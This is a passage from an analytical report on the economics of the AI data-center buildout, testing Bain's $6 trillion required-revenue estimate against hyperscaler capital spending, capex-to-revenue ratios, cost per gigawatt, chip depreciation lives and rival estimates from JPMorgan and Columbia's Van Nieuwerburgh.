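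Amazon and Microsoft also offered evidence of demand from ordinary businesses. Spending by Fortune 500 companies on Bedrock, the Amazon service through which customers use AI models from several developers, rose nearly sevenfold in a year, according to 鲍. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that the number of customers paying by usage for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, grew by more than 75% in one quarter. These businesses are the customers' customers Cahn asked about in 2023. This growth is encouraging, but without dollar amounts nobody can tell how much of the backlog such businesses could replace if the AI developers stopped buying.

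Meta argues instead that AI will become cheaper to run. It told investors that Muse, its AI, needs a lot of computing now but should become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That would help Meta profit from its own services. But customers of a company that rents out computing could each need less of it, unless usage grows at least as fast as efficiency.

### Spending that companies can still cancel

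Bain's $6 trillion applies only if the world spends $1.5 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2031. Most of that spending is a forecast. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have given dollar ranges for 2026, but for 2027 they have used phrases such as "meaningfully more" and "increase significantly". Boards will decide on most of the 2031 spending after seeing several more years of sales. If sales are weak, companies can build less, which would reduce the revenue they need.

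A company that has already put up a data center can still slow its spending by filling the building with chips more gradually. Servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter, and data centers made up the rest.

So far, though, companies have mostly raised their spending plans. In January the four companies expected to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, and by October the figure had risen to $740 billion. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion over the summer, but because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because customers had lost interest. Bain's spending figure has tripled since its 2025 report, and the earlier figure was already the top of its expectations, as Mitchell reported in *AI demands could drive USD $500 billion annual data centre spend* (2025). The forecast could rise again if sales don't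 disappoint.

Companies also can't cancel spending they have already signed contracts for. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026. The commitments include electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, so they aren't all capital spending. Alphabet had also agreed to $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not yet started. Some of its obligations run past 2031. Meta has committed to pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, and then to rent the sites starting in 2028 and 2029.

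Alphabet has taken on another $98.5 billion in backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. For instance, it has promised to pay the owners of certain data centers if their tenants don't. Tenants are most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, which is also when Alphabet would want to cut its own spending.

Rivalry may delay cuts too. According to 鲍, Jassy said that Amazon had to invest to keep its lead while AWS grew toward a trillion dollars, though he conceded that spreading the spending over 25 years would be more convenient. If the other builders think as he does, each will keep signing contracts while it waits for someone else to slow down first.

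Building less would not recover the money already spent, either. Bain's division doesn't account for this because it uses only one year's spending. If every company stopped building in 2031, capital spending and Bain's required revenue would both be zero, but the data centers built in the preceding years would still have to earn back their cost. The bank JPMorgan bases its target on that cost and the return investors want, and its figure is much lower than Bain's. Its advantage for testing the optimists' case is that companies can't eliminate the target by canceling next year's orders.

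## Whether the spending forecast and the 25% ratio hold up

Unlike JPMorgan's target, Bain's $6 trillion depends on only two numbers, the $1.5 trillion of spending in 2031 and the 25% ratio. The spending forecast holds up fairly well and may even be too low. The ratio is harder to defend, because the companies building the data centers currently spend far more than 25% of their sales on them, and a ratio taken from a settled business may not suit one that is growing fast.

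### The spending forecast

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the five hyperscalers' capital spending from their financial filings. The companies spent $155 billion in 2022 and $150 billion in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. They spent $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, and by June their plans for 2026 came to about $755 billion. Bain's $780 billion fits this record and may now be slightly low. Fitzgerald puts Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion, and adding Wachter and Wachter's $65 billion for Oracle gives $785 billion to $805 billion.

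Spending has therefore grown by about 70% a year since 2023. Bain's forecast is for much slower growth, since going from $780 billion to $1.5 trillion in five years takes only 14% a year. At 70% a year, spending would pass $1.5 trillion in 2028. Wachter and Wachter estimate from signed contracts, leases and planned capacity that the five companies will spend $1.09 trillion in 2027, though no company has given a formal figure for that year. If that estimate is right, spending would need to grow by only about 8% a year after 2027 to meet Bain's forecast.

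Earlier forecasts have nearly always proved too low. IEEE ComSoc (2025), the technology blog of a society of communications engineers, reported that the five companies planned to add about $2 trillion of AI-related assets by 2030. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, the companies will spend almost that much in 2026 and 2027 alone, although not all of it on AI.

Some of the apparent growth comes from differences in counting. Early in the year, Futurum's *AI Capex 2026* (2026) put the five companies' plans at $660 billion to $690 billion. Its figures for Amazon and Alphabet match Wachter and Wachter's, but its figure for Microsoft is $120 billion or more, while theirs is $175 billion. Microsoft gives no official forecast for the year, its fiscal year ends in June, and its total includes some leased equipment that other companies leave out. Analysts' totals can therefore differ by tens of billions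 of dollars even if no company changes its plans.

Goldman Sachs has published the model closest to Bain's. In *Tracking Trillions*, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) start from Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's data-center sales and assume that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on AI computing. From that they calculate how many chips the world will buy, how much power the chips will draw, and what the buildings and power plants will cost. They project $765 billion of AI capital spending in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031, within 7% of Bain's figure.

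The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Lee and Greenbaum call their model a set of scenarios and not a forecast, and they make no attempt to predict how much AI anyone will buy. If the analysts who follow Nvidia are too optimistic, so is the model. Bain may well have drawn on the same expectations, which anyone in the industry can read. (The closeness of the two figures for 2026 is partly a coincidence, since Goldman's covers only AI, but worldwide.)

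Bain's $6 trillion is yearly revenue, but it is easy to confuse with two estimates of total spending. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2025 that data centers worldwide would need $6.7 trillion by 2030. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects $10.3 trillion of investment in the United States alone.

| Forecast | What it covers | Total | Highest year given |
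|---|---|---|---|
| Bain | New data centers worldwide, through 2030 | $5–6.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion (2031, with upgrades) |
| Lee and Greenbaum | AI infrastructure worldwide, 2026–2031 | $7.6 trillion | $1.6 trillion (2031) |
| Gartner | AI providers, 2026–2030 | about $7 trillion | nearly $2 trillion (2030) |
| McKinsey | Data centers worldwide, through 2030 | $6.7 trillion | |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | United States, 2025–2032 | $10.3 trillion | |

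Without 2031, Lee and Greenbaum's total is $6 trillion, inside Bain's range. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate is the outlier. Even if everything the five hyperscalers spent in 2025 and plan to spend in 2026, about $1.2 trillion, went to the United States, U.S. spending would have to average $1.5 trillion a year over the other six years to match it, which is Bain's figure for the whole world. Van Nieuwerburgh works from a pipeline of projects, expecting 183 GW to be complete by 2032 and another 118 GW later. Developers don't finish everything they propose, so the estimate is probably near the top of the plausible range.

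### What a gigawatt costs

All of these totals depend on the price of a gigawatt of data center capacity, and estimates of that price differ by a factor of two. Van Nieuwerburgh gets $41 billion by pricing a 200-megawatt campus at $8.2 billion and multiplying by five. Cooling and other overheads use about a sixth of the campus's power, and the rest runs roughly 1,170 Nvidia racks, each holding 72 GPUs and costing about $4 million. With networking and other equipment, the computing hardware comes to $5.6 billion. The building adds $2.2 billion and the power connection $0.4 billion.

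Lee and Greenbaum's assumptions imply a price of $37 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, though they don't give one themselves. Each chip costs $80,500, including its share of the surrounding equipment, and draws 3 kilowatts, or 3.6 with overheads. A gigawatt therefore powers about 278,000 chips, which cost $22 billion. At $15 million per megawatt, the building costs another $12 billion to $15 billion, depending on whether the megawatts include overheads. New power plants add $2.5 billion.

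The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* gives two more estimates: $36 billion from analysts at the research firm Bernstein, and $60 billion to $80 billion from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The last column shows the cost of the nearly 150 GW that Bain expects the world to add by 2030.

| Estimate | Cost per GW | Cost of 150 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | $36 billion | $5.4 trillion |
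| Lee and Greenbaum's assumptions | $37–40 billion | $5.6–6.0 trillion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | $41 billion | $6.2 trillion |
| Huang | $60–80 billion | $9–12 trillion |

Bain's range comes to $33 billion to $43 billion per GW, which agrees with every estimate except Huang's. Huang knows the prices of the next chips better than outsiders do, but he also sells most of what goes into the building and has reason to describe a large market. Van Nieuwerburgh said on a podcast that costs rise by about 4% a year, according to 许, in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*. At that rate, a gigawatt that cost $41 billion in 2025 would cost $52 billion in 2031.

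金融界 reports that Bain also expects data center sites to grow, with many approaching 2 GW by 2027 and the largest reaching perhaps 9 GW by the end of 2030. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price per gigawatt, a 9 GW campus would cost about $370 billion, nearly as much as all five hyperscalers combined spent in 2025.

The cost per gigawatt also helps explain why Bain's spending forecast rose so much in a year. Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) put the world's computing needs in 2030 at 200 GW and the spending to meet them at about $500 billion a year. According to Dina, the 150 GW of new capacity in the 2026 edition would almost triple the world's total, which implies somewhat more than 75 GW today and around 230 GW in 2030. The capacity forecast therefore rose by about 15%, while the forecast of average yearly spending through 2030 at least doubled, to between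 $1 trillion and $1.3 trillion.

Spending $500 billion a year for five years would have paid for the growth from 75 GW to 200 GW at about $20 billion per gigawatt, half of what most analysts now estimate. Bain seems to have changed its estimate of what data centers cost much more than its estimate of how many the world will build. Part of the difference may come from definitions, because the 2025 chapter describes the cost of new data centers, while the $1.5 trillion also includes upgrades to existing ones. The two editions may also measure capacity differently. The later date adds a little more, because spending rises each year.

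This makes the new target harder to reach than a tripling suggests. The 2025 edition's $2 trillion of revenue from 200 GW came to $10 billion a year per gigawatt. If the world has 260 GW in 2031, allowing another 30 GW for the extra year, $6 trillion comes to $23 billion per gigawatt. Customers would have to pay more than twice as much for computing that uses the same amount of power. They might if newer chips do much more computing per watt, as they have so far.

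### What could hold spending down

Electricity is the most obvious limit. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a 200-megawatt campus uses as much electricity as 170,000 American households. At that rate, 150 GW would supply about 128 million households, nearly every one in the country. Bain warned in 2025 that new power plants and transmission lines can take four years or longer, so work on much of the supply for 2030 needs to be under way already. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) lists the wait for a grid connection among the obstacles that are becoming structural.

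Chips are also in short supply, and Bain named shortages of construction crews, electrical switchgear and advanced cooling as well. Demand for capacity exceeded supply in March, and S&P Global (2026) included in that demand the needs of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft as well as those of their outside customers.

On November 3, 2026, American voters opposed data centers in most of the local ballot measures about them. A town can stop a project, but the developer can often build elsewhere, so these votes are more likely to delay or relocate spending than to cancel it. The $68 billion of projects that opponents delayed or blocked in the June quarter would have paid for less than 2 GW. Such votes would matter much more if they spread to whole states or to the few regions with spare power.

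Lee and Greenbaum expect bottlenecks to slow construction without reducing it much, and some shortages increase spending. A company that can't get a grid connection, for example, may pay for its own generators beside the data center, which it wouldn't otherwise need. Lee and Greenbaum see a greater danger in a long series of delays. If enough projects stall at once, investors may cut back because they are unsure the revenue will arrive in time.

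Bain calculates required revenue by dividing spending by 25%. Required revenue therefore falls when a shortage stops a project, which makes sense. But when a shortage makes a project more expensive, required revenue oddly rises by four times the extra cost, even though the owner has no more computing to sell. If companies overspent by $10 billion on generators every year, Bain's method would require $40 billion more in annual sales.

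Cheaper computing could reduce spending too. Nvidia keeps about 75% of the price of its data-center GPUs as gross margin, so a chip that sells for $100 costs about $25 to make. A competitor with a 50% margin could sell a similar chip for $50. Better algorithms could also reduce spending, and Bain's 2025 chapter gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

But customers may use more computing when it gets cheaper. Lee and Greenbaum roughly assume this in their main scenario, where cheaper chips change who earns the profit but leave total spending about the same. Van Nieuwerburgh takes a similar view and, according to 许, quoted a developer who described a 12-mile queue of waiting uses. But that queue may reflect today's prices, many of which investors subsidize. Lee and Greenbaum also think it plausible that buyers will start to economize as AI companies focus more on their margins.

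(The assumption that moves Lee and Greenbaum's total the most is how soon owners replace their chips, which also affects what each data center must earn.)

If the boom lasts, $1.5 trillion is a sensible middle estimate for 2031. For spending to be only $1 trillion, it would have to stop growing at about the level Wachter and Wachter expect in 2027. It could reach $2 trillion with no more growth than Gartner already forecasts. At Bain's ratio, $1 trillion in spending would require $4 trillion in revenue, and $2 trillion would require $8 trillion.

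### How 25% compares with the companies' accounts

Bain says little to justify the 25% ratio. The 2025 chapter refers to an analysis of "sustainable ratios of capex to revenue for cloud service providers", and the 2026 edition refers to trends among the same companies. The ratio can be roughly checked against the hyperscalers' accounts.

Amazon's annual reports list AWS's additions to property and equipment separately from those of the rest of the company. AWS added about $28 billion in 2022 on sales of $80 billion, a ratio of 35%, and about $25 billion in 2023 on sales of $91 billion, or 27%. So 25% is a fair but slightly low estimate for a large cloud business in a year of relatively low investment.

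The ratio used to be lower for whole companies because selling groceries or search ads takes fewer data centers per dollar of sales. In their annual reports, the five hyperscalers reported combined sales of about $1.15 trillion in 2022 and $1.66 trillion in 2025. The table compares these sales with the capital spending figures that Wachter and Wachter collected.

| Companies and year | Capital spending | Revenue | Ratio |
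|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers, 2022 | $155 billion | $1.15 trillion | 13% |
| AWS only, 2023 | $25 billion | $91 billion | 27% |
| Five hyperscalers, 2025 | $381 billion | $1.66 trillion | 23% |
| Oracle, year to May 2026 | $65 billion | $67 billion | 97% |
| Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, 2026, cloud revenue only | $555 billion | $562 billion | 99% |

The last row divides three companies' total planned spending for 2026 by their cloud revenue in the September quarter, multiplied by four. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the spending includes Amazon's warehouses and the chips behind Google's search engine, which makes it too high, while Microsoft's cloud revenue includes ordinary office software, which makes it too low. Even so, cloud companies are spending roughly a dollar for each dollar of cloud sales, four times what Bain considers sustainable.

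If the five hyperscalers' total sales grow by a fifth in 2026, to about $2 trillion, Bain's $780 billion spending forecast will equal 39% of those sales. The $3.1 trillion of revenue that Bain's 25% ratio would require is about one and a half times that total, which includes sales of books, phones, advertising and video games.

Some of the $780 billion has nothing to do with AI. If the companies still spend $155 billion a year on the kinds of things they built in 2022, the remaining $625 billion would require $2.5 trillion of AI revenue, which is still more than their total sales. Either the companies have overbuilt enormously, or Bain's rule doesn't apply to a year like 2026. Both are probably partly true, but the rule would fail in such a year even if every data center turned out to be a good investment.

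### What growth does to the ratio

A company has to build a data center before it can sell what the data center produces, so its capital spending in a given year depends on the sales it expects later. The ratio, however, divides that spending by the same year's sales.

Suppose a cloud company needs $100 billion of buildings and equipment to make $100 billion a year in sales. Bain's figures are in about the same proportion, with $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion of new data centers by 2030 and $6 trillion of sales in 2031. If a fifth of these buildings and equipment need replacing each year, the company spends $20 billion a year to stay the same size. If it expects sales to grow by 5% next year, it spends another $5 billion, and its ratio of capital spending to sales is 25%. The ratio is 50% if it expects to grow by 30% and 120% if it expects to double, although the data centers are equally profitable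 in each case.

The table applies different ratios to Bain's $1.5 trillion. The revenue gap assumes that existing kinds of AI products bring in $1.8 trillion, the most that Bain expects. The last column shows the growth that would give the imaginary company each ratio.

| Capex-to-revenue ratio | Required revenue | Revenue gap | Growth in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $7.5 trillion | $5.7 trillion | none |
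| 25% | $6.0 trillion | $4.2 trillion | 5% a year |
| 35% | $4.3 trillion | $2.5 trillion | 15% a year |
| 50% | $3.0 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 30% a year |

Bain forecasts that spending will rise by about 14% a year until 2031. If the industry were still growing at that rate then, the ratio in the example would be 34% and the required revenue would be $4.4 trillion, well below Bain's estimate of $6 trillion.

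But growth only postpones the need for higher sales. If companies kept spending $1.5 trillion a year and stopped growing, the ratio of spending to sales would have to fall to 20%, so sales would eventually have to reach $7.5 trillion. An investor who accepts a high ratio in 2031 because the industry is still expanding is counting on even higher sales in 2032 and 2033.

Fast growth accounts for a good part of today's high ratios. Based on their September-quarter reports, cloud revenue at Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft grew by about 44% in a year. In the example, that growth gives a ratio of 64%, compared with 99% in their accounts. The companies may be expecting growth to speed up, as it has been. Tunguz had earlier recorded growth of 37% at AWS, 43% at Microsoft's Azure and 82% at Google Cloud, and all three were higher in the September quarter. The rest of the difference may come from spending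 on warehouses and search engines or from overbuilding, and an investor can't tell which from the ratio alone.

AI may also need a permanently higher ratio than the older cloud business did. According to Lee and Greenbaum, an ordinary cloud data center cost roughly $10 million per megawatt to build, excluding the computers, while new AI sites cost $15 million to $20 million. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that a rack of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, while an ordinary rack often drew 5 to 10. A business that spends more on equipment can still make money by spending less elsewhere. At a ratio of 50%, the industry would have $1.5 trillion left each year for electricity, staff, research and profit, compared with $4.5 trillion at Bain's 25%.

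The gap would disappear only if the ratio of capital spending to revenue were very high. Capital spending of $1.5 trillion is 83% of revenue if revenue is $1.8 trillion, and 125% if it is $1.2 trillion. Companies can sustain such ratios for a few years if they have other income or willing lenders, but hardly permanently. So although the $6 trillion figure depends on the ratio chosen, Bain's conclusion that existing kinds of products can't support the spending holds for almost any reasonable ratio.

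Wachter and Wachter offer a check that uses no such ratio. They estimate that AI would have to become about 2.7 times as productive for the hyperscalers' planned spending through 2027 just to break even, given the return investors demand. That gain alone would add about 5 percentage points to economic growth by 2030, close to the extra point a year that Crawford says the buildout needs. In their mildest scenario, AI makes up 8% of the economy in 2030. For the United States that would be just under $3 trillion, about half of Bain's figure, though it counts the value that AI companies add and not their total sales, which would be larger. The method also assumes that the companies are investing sensibly, so it shows what they must believe about AI without testing whether they are right.

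### Which revenue should count

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and both use AI chips to decide what people see. If the existing sales of Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle counted toward the $6 trillion, they would already cover a third of it.

Including sales that existed before the boom would be too generous, because they needed much less capital spending. It is fairer to compare the additional spending with the additional sales. From 2022 to 2025, the five companies' yearly capital spending rose by $226 billion and their yearly sales rose by about $506 billion. That is $2.24 of extra sales for each extra dollar of spending, compared with the $4 Bain requires. Much of the increase in sales also came from shopping, advertising and software that would have grown anyway. But the comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because some of the 2025 spending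 was for data centers that hadn't opened yet.

The extra revenue from better advertising is a return on AI and should be counted, but it is hard to separate from growth that would have happened without the chips.

Defensive spending is harder to classify. Google might build data centers mainly to stop users from leaving its search engine for someone else's chatbot. The investment could be worthwhile for Google because it would protect existing advertising revenue, but it wouldn't increase the industry's total revenue. Some of the $100 billion to $200 billion that Bain expects from chatbots that carry ads and replace much of web search may not be new revenue either, since advertisers would pay part of it with money they now spend on search.

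Bain itself counted existing spending in its 2025 edition. It supposed that companies moved all the computing they run on their own premises to the cloud, and that they put everything AI saved them in sales, marketing, customer support and research, about 20% of those budgets, into new data centers. Even then they fell $800 billion short of the $2 trillion needed. In 2026 Bain looked instead at what AI products might sell for, so the $800 billion and the $4.2 trillion are gaps of different kinds. The earlier one remained after businesses had handed over their entire budgets for in-house computing, including the part that pays for payroll systems and email.

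## How chip lifetimes and required returns change the required revenue

A bank sets the yearly payment on a mortgage to cover the interest and repay the loan by an agreed date. An investor can use the same arithmetic to calculate a data center's capital charge, which is the amount it must earn each year. Bain divides by 25% instead of doing this calculation.

### What a gigawatt has to earn

If an asset earns the same amount every year, the formula is:

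capital charge = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

K is the asset's cost, r is the required return per year (10% is 0.10), and n is the number of years the asset can earn money. The term (1 + r)^−n is what a dollar due in n years is worth today to an investor who requires a return of r. At 10%, a dollar due in five years is worth 62 cents today.

At a 10% return, a chip that costs $100 and lasts five years has a capital charge of 100 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻⁵), or $26.38 a year. In the first year, $10 of that is the investor's return and $16.38 pays back part of the $100. That leaves $83.62 invested, so the second year's return falls to $8.36 and slightly more of the charge goes to repayment. The fifth payment brings the balance to zero. Straight-line depreciation alone would be $20 a year, so the required return raises the annual charge by about a third.

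A data center contains assets with different lives, and each needs its own charge. At $41 billion for a 1 GW site, Van Nieuwerburgh attributes about two-thirds of the cost to computing equipment and one-third to the building and its power supply. Suppose the equipment lasts five years and the rest lasts 20:

Equipment: $27.3 billion × 0.264 = $7.2 billion a year

Building and power: $13.7 billion × 0.117 = $1.6 billion a year

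The site has to earn about $8.8 billion a year before running costs. The table shows this figure, in billions of dollars a year, for other chip lifetimes and required returns.

| Life of the equipment | 8% return | 10% return | 12% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12.0 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 14.2 |
| 5 years | 8.2 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 10.3 |
| 7 years | 6.6 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 8.8 |

The life of the chips matters more than the required return. Raising the return from 10% to 15% adds $1.5 billion to the five-year charge, while shortening chip life by two years adds $3.8 billion. The life of the building hardly matters, since extending it from 20 years to 30 would save less than $0.2 billion a year.

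The formula also assumes that chips earn as much in their last year as in their first, which is optimistic. If newer chips reduce the equipment's revenue by 20% a year, it has to bring in $10.3 billion in the first year instead of $7.2 billion, to make up for the decline to $4.2 billion by the fifth year.

Electricity for 1 GW adds $1 billion to $2 billion a year, according to an estimate that *AI Capex & Datacenters*, an anonymous research wiki, attributes to David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI. Using 1 GW around the clock takes 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the lower figure implies a plausible price of about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. With electricity included, the site needs about $10 billion to $11 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years, and about $14 billion to $15 billion if it lasts three. These totals exclude staff, repairs, insurance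 and property taxes.

Owners may be getting roughly the lower amount now. Rosa Del Mar (2026), a machine-written digest of remarks by the chip analyst Dylan Patel, puts the price of renting a gigawatt of computing at about $10 billion a year. This is thin evidence, but it allows a rough test. After paying $1.5 billion for electricity, the owner has $8.5 billion left. On a $41 billion site, that is a return of almost 9% if the equipment lasts five years and about 14% if it lasts seven. If it lasts only three, the owner loses money, because just recovering the cost would take $9.8 billion a year.

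### The lives in the companies' accounts

Every company has to choose a useful life for the hardware in its accounts, and the hyperscalers lengthened theirs in the early 2020s. Amazon went from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). theCUBE Research notes that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all eventually moved to six. Microsoft went from four years to six at the start of its 2023 fiscal year. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expected the change to add about $3.7 billion to that year's operating income, according to shittysits in *The Useful Life Question*.

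In 2025 the companies stopped changing their estimates of equipment life in the same direction. Amazon shortened the estimated life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five. It also retired some equipment early, which cost about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. In a filing quoted by Behind the Balance Sheet, Amazon blamed faster technological change, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". Meta lengthened the estimated life of most of its servers to five and a half years. Hudson Labs found that this cut Meta's depreciation by $2.29 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and raised its net income by $1.96 billion.

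Amazon and Meta changed their lifetime estimates for similar technology in opposite directions. They use their chips differently, so they could both be right, but the difference shows how much judgment the accounting rules allow. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) reported in July that Microsoft has since made another change in its own favor.

Changing a chip's accounting life doesn't affect how long it works or what it can earn. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip that a company writes off over four years, at $10,000 a year. If the company stretches the life to eight years, the annual expense halves and profit rises, "though nothing real has changed". The capital charge depends on how long the chip actually earns money. In the 1 GW example, the charge is $7.9 billion with a six-year life, $0.9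 billion less than with a five-year life. An owner that assumes six years and gets five will therefore earn a return of less than 10%, but not disastrously less.

The critics think companies overstate the hardware's life by much more than one year. Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, believes that companies replace it every two to three years. He estimates that using those lifetimes would lower the big cloud companies' reported earnings for 2026 through 2028 by more than $176 billion, according to the National Law Review. A two-year chip life would raise the charge in the example to $17.3 billion, nearly twice the five-year figure.

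Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, quotes the accusation that such accounting is one of the "common frauds of the modern era" but isn't persuaded that the useful lives are unreasonable. The weakness Cooper sees is that American accounting rules don't require a company to split an asset into parts that wear out at different speeds, so investors can't see how much of the total is chips. Also, when a company changes its estimate of an asset's useful life, it doesn't restate past years but spreads the remaining cost over the remaining years.

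The second rule can hide a problem from investors for years, even when a company's estimates are honest. Suppose a company writes off a $100 chip over six years and decides after three that the chip will last only four. It has charged $50 so far, at under $17 a year, and must now charge the other $50 in a single year. Its profits don't reflect the shorter lifetime until it changes the estimate, when the annual expense triples.

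Depreciation will rise sharply in any case. S&P Global Market Intelligence expects capital spending by S&P 500 companies to reach a record 206% of their depreciation, with the five hyperscalers driving much of it, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). If the companies held spending steady at that level, their depreciation would eventually roughly double.

### How long chips go on earning

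People disagree about how long chips last partly because they use "worn out" in two different ways. Fortune (2026) reported in April on criticism from Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates, who counts an asset as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers depreciation, running costs and the cost of capital. By that test, Brightman thinks AI hardware lasts much less than the five or six years assumed in the accounts.

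But an owner who has already paid for a chip won't switch it off at that point, because it's worth running as long as it brings in more than it costs to run. On Lee and Greenbaum's assumptions, a gigawatt powers about 278,000 chips, which cost $80,500 each including the surrounding equipment. Sacks's range for electricity then comes to between $3,600 and $7,200 per chip per year. To earn 10% over five years, each chip must bring in about $21,000 a year on top of its electricity costs. An owner might therefore keep running chips that bring in half the revenue needed for that return, or even less.

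Rajgopal argues that chips still in use don't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earned enough. He tried to reconstruct Meta's fleet of chips from public data to see how much an outsider could learn. He picked Meta because it doesn't rent computing to customers, which makes its numbers easier to read, and because it has revealed more about its chips than its rivals have. He wants companies to publish enough for investors to test the accounting and the returns separately.

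Rental prices are better evidence than the fact that chips still work, because they show what someone will pay. SemiAnalysis, Patel's research firm, found that the price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, had risen 40% from its low in October 2025. Few critics predicted that a chip of that age would get more expensive to rent. A forecast of steady decline from 2025 would have been too pessimistic for at least the following year.

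Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued at a conference in November 2026 that better software can also keep old hardware productive for longer. Nvidia says its customers assume chip lives of four to six years because that is how long they have seen the chips stay useful. Both companies have an interest in how long chips are expected to last, especially Nvidia, because buyers will pay less for a chip if they expect to use it for three years instead of six.

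The rental evidence is limited because it comes from a shortage. EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) quotes Van Nieuwerburgh's warning about today's scarcity: "It cannot establish what pricing will look like after today's construction pipeline opens." SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips now generate 30 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models produce) per second as the previous generation, which includes the H100, did a year earlier. Some of that gain comes from software, which can also speed up older chips. But once supply catches up, customers who pay by the token will have little reason to pay owners of older chips much.

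A shortage of electricity could shorten chips' useful lives even while demand stays strong. If a site can't get more power, an old chip uses electricity that would let a new one do far more work. The owner may then replace chips that still earn money because new ones would earn much more. The capital charge would still have to recover the cost of the old chips over fewer years.

Most outside forecasters assume chip lifetimes between those the critics propose and those companies use in their accounts. theCUBE Research thinks GPUs can be used for less demanding work as they age, but expects Nvidia's faster releases to shorten depreciation lives from six years to about five. According to a presentation by the bank MUFG, McKinsey assumed that owners replace AI chips every four years when it estimated the spending needed for AI at $5.2 trillion by 2030. Lenders also have reason to be careful.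 A March draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper compares loans backed by GPUs with aircraft leasing, and notes that AI hardware has a shorter life and more risk of becoming obsolete than aircraft.

Five years is a fair working assumption for how long the chips last, and four is a cautious one. But the chips from this boom haven't been in use long enough to test either figure. The hyperscalers' spending began rising steeply only in 2024, so most of the money has gone into equipment less than three years old.

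### JPMorgan's $650 billion

The best-known estimate based on a required return is JPMorgan's, from November 2025. The bank modeled more than $5 trillion of AI investment through 2030 and calculated that a 10% return would require about $650 billion of annual revenue "into perpetuity" (quoted in 3DTested's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*). That is about a ninth of Bain's $6 trillion, although Bain expects a similar amount of total investment.

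Much of the difference comes from JPMorgan's assumption that the revenue continues "into perpetuity." An investor who earns 10% a year forever on $5.1 trillion receives $510 billion a year and doesn't need the original money back. That leaves $140 billion of JPMorgan's $650 billion in annual revenue for everything else. JPMorgan expected about 122 GW of new capacity, and at Sacks's prices the electricity alone would cost $122 billion to $244 billion a year. If chips make up two-thirds of the investment and last five years, replacing them would cost another $680 billion a year, which is more than the entire revenue.

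JPMorgan's figure of $650 billion a year makes more sense as a payment over a fixed period, since it can't pay for data centers that run forever. At a 10% return, it recovers $5 trillion in a little over 15 years, but few people expect a chip to last that long. If everything lasted five years, the required payment would be about $1.3 trillion a year. If the equipment lasted five years and the buildings 20, it would be about $1.1 trillion, or $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion with electricity included. On ordinary assumptions about chip lifetimes, JPMorgan's figure is about half of what is needed.

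Fortune (2026) reported in June that JPMorgan has since raised its estimate of the investment from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. If the required revenue rose in proportion, it would be about $700 billion. J.P. Morgan Asset Management, the bank's fund-management arm, still gives $650 billion as the revenue needed for a 10% return on "current AI investments". But the report it cites covered all the investment the bank expected companies to make through 2030, most of which they hadn't yet made.

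### Columbia's $3.55 trillion

Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School, accounts for chip life explicitly, and his estimate is much closer to Bain's. In his model, American data centers alone would need $3.55 trillion a year in revenue once they were all running normally, though he doesn't predict that they will earn it. The estimate covers 188 GW of new capacity in operation by 2032 and nearly $9 trillion of investment from 2025 onward. EconoTimes reports that he assumes a six-year life for computing equipment and a 10% unlevered return, the return on the whole investment before any borrowing. He also assumes that half of revenue is left after operating costs.

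This figure, from October 2026, updates the paper he wrote for Brookings a month earlier. EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* (2026) gives the September figures as about $3.7 trillion of annual revenue for 183 GW, with $10.3 trillion of investment. The September total included money for some projects that would open after 2032. The October model leaves out later proposals, which probably explains most of the drop in investment. Required revenue fell by only 5%.

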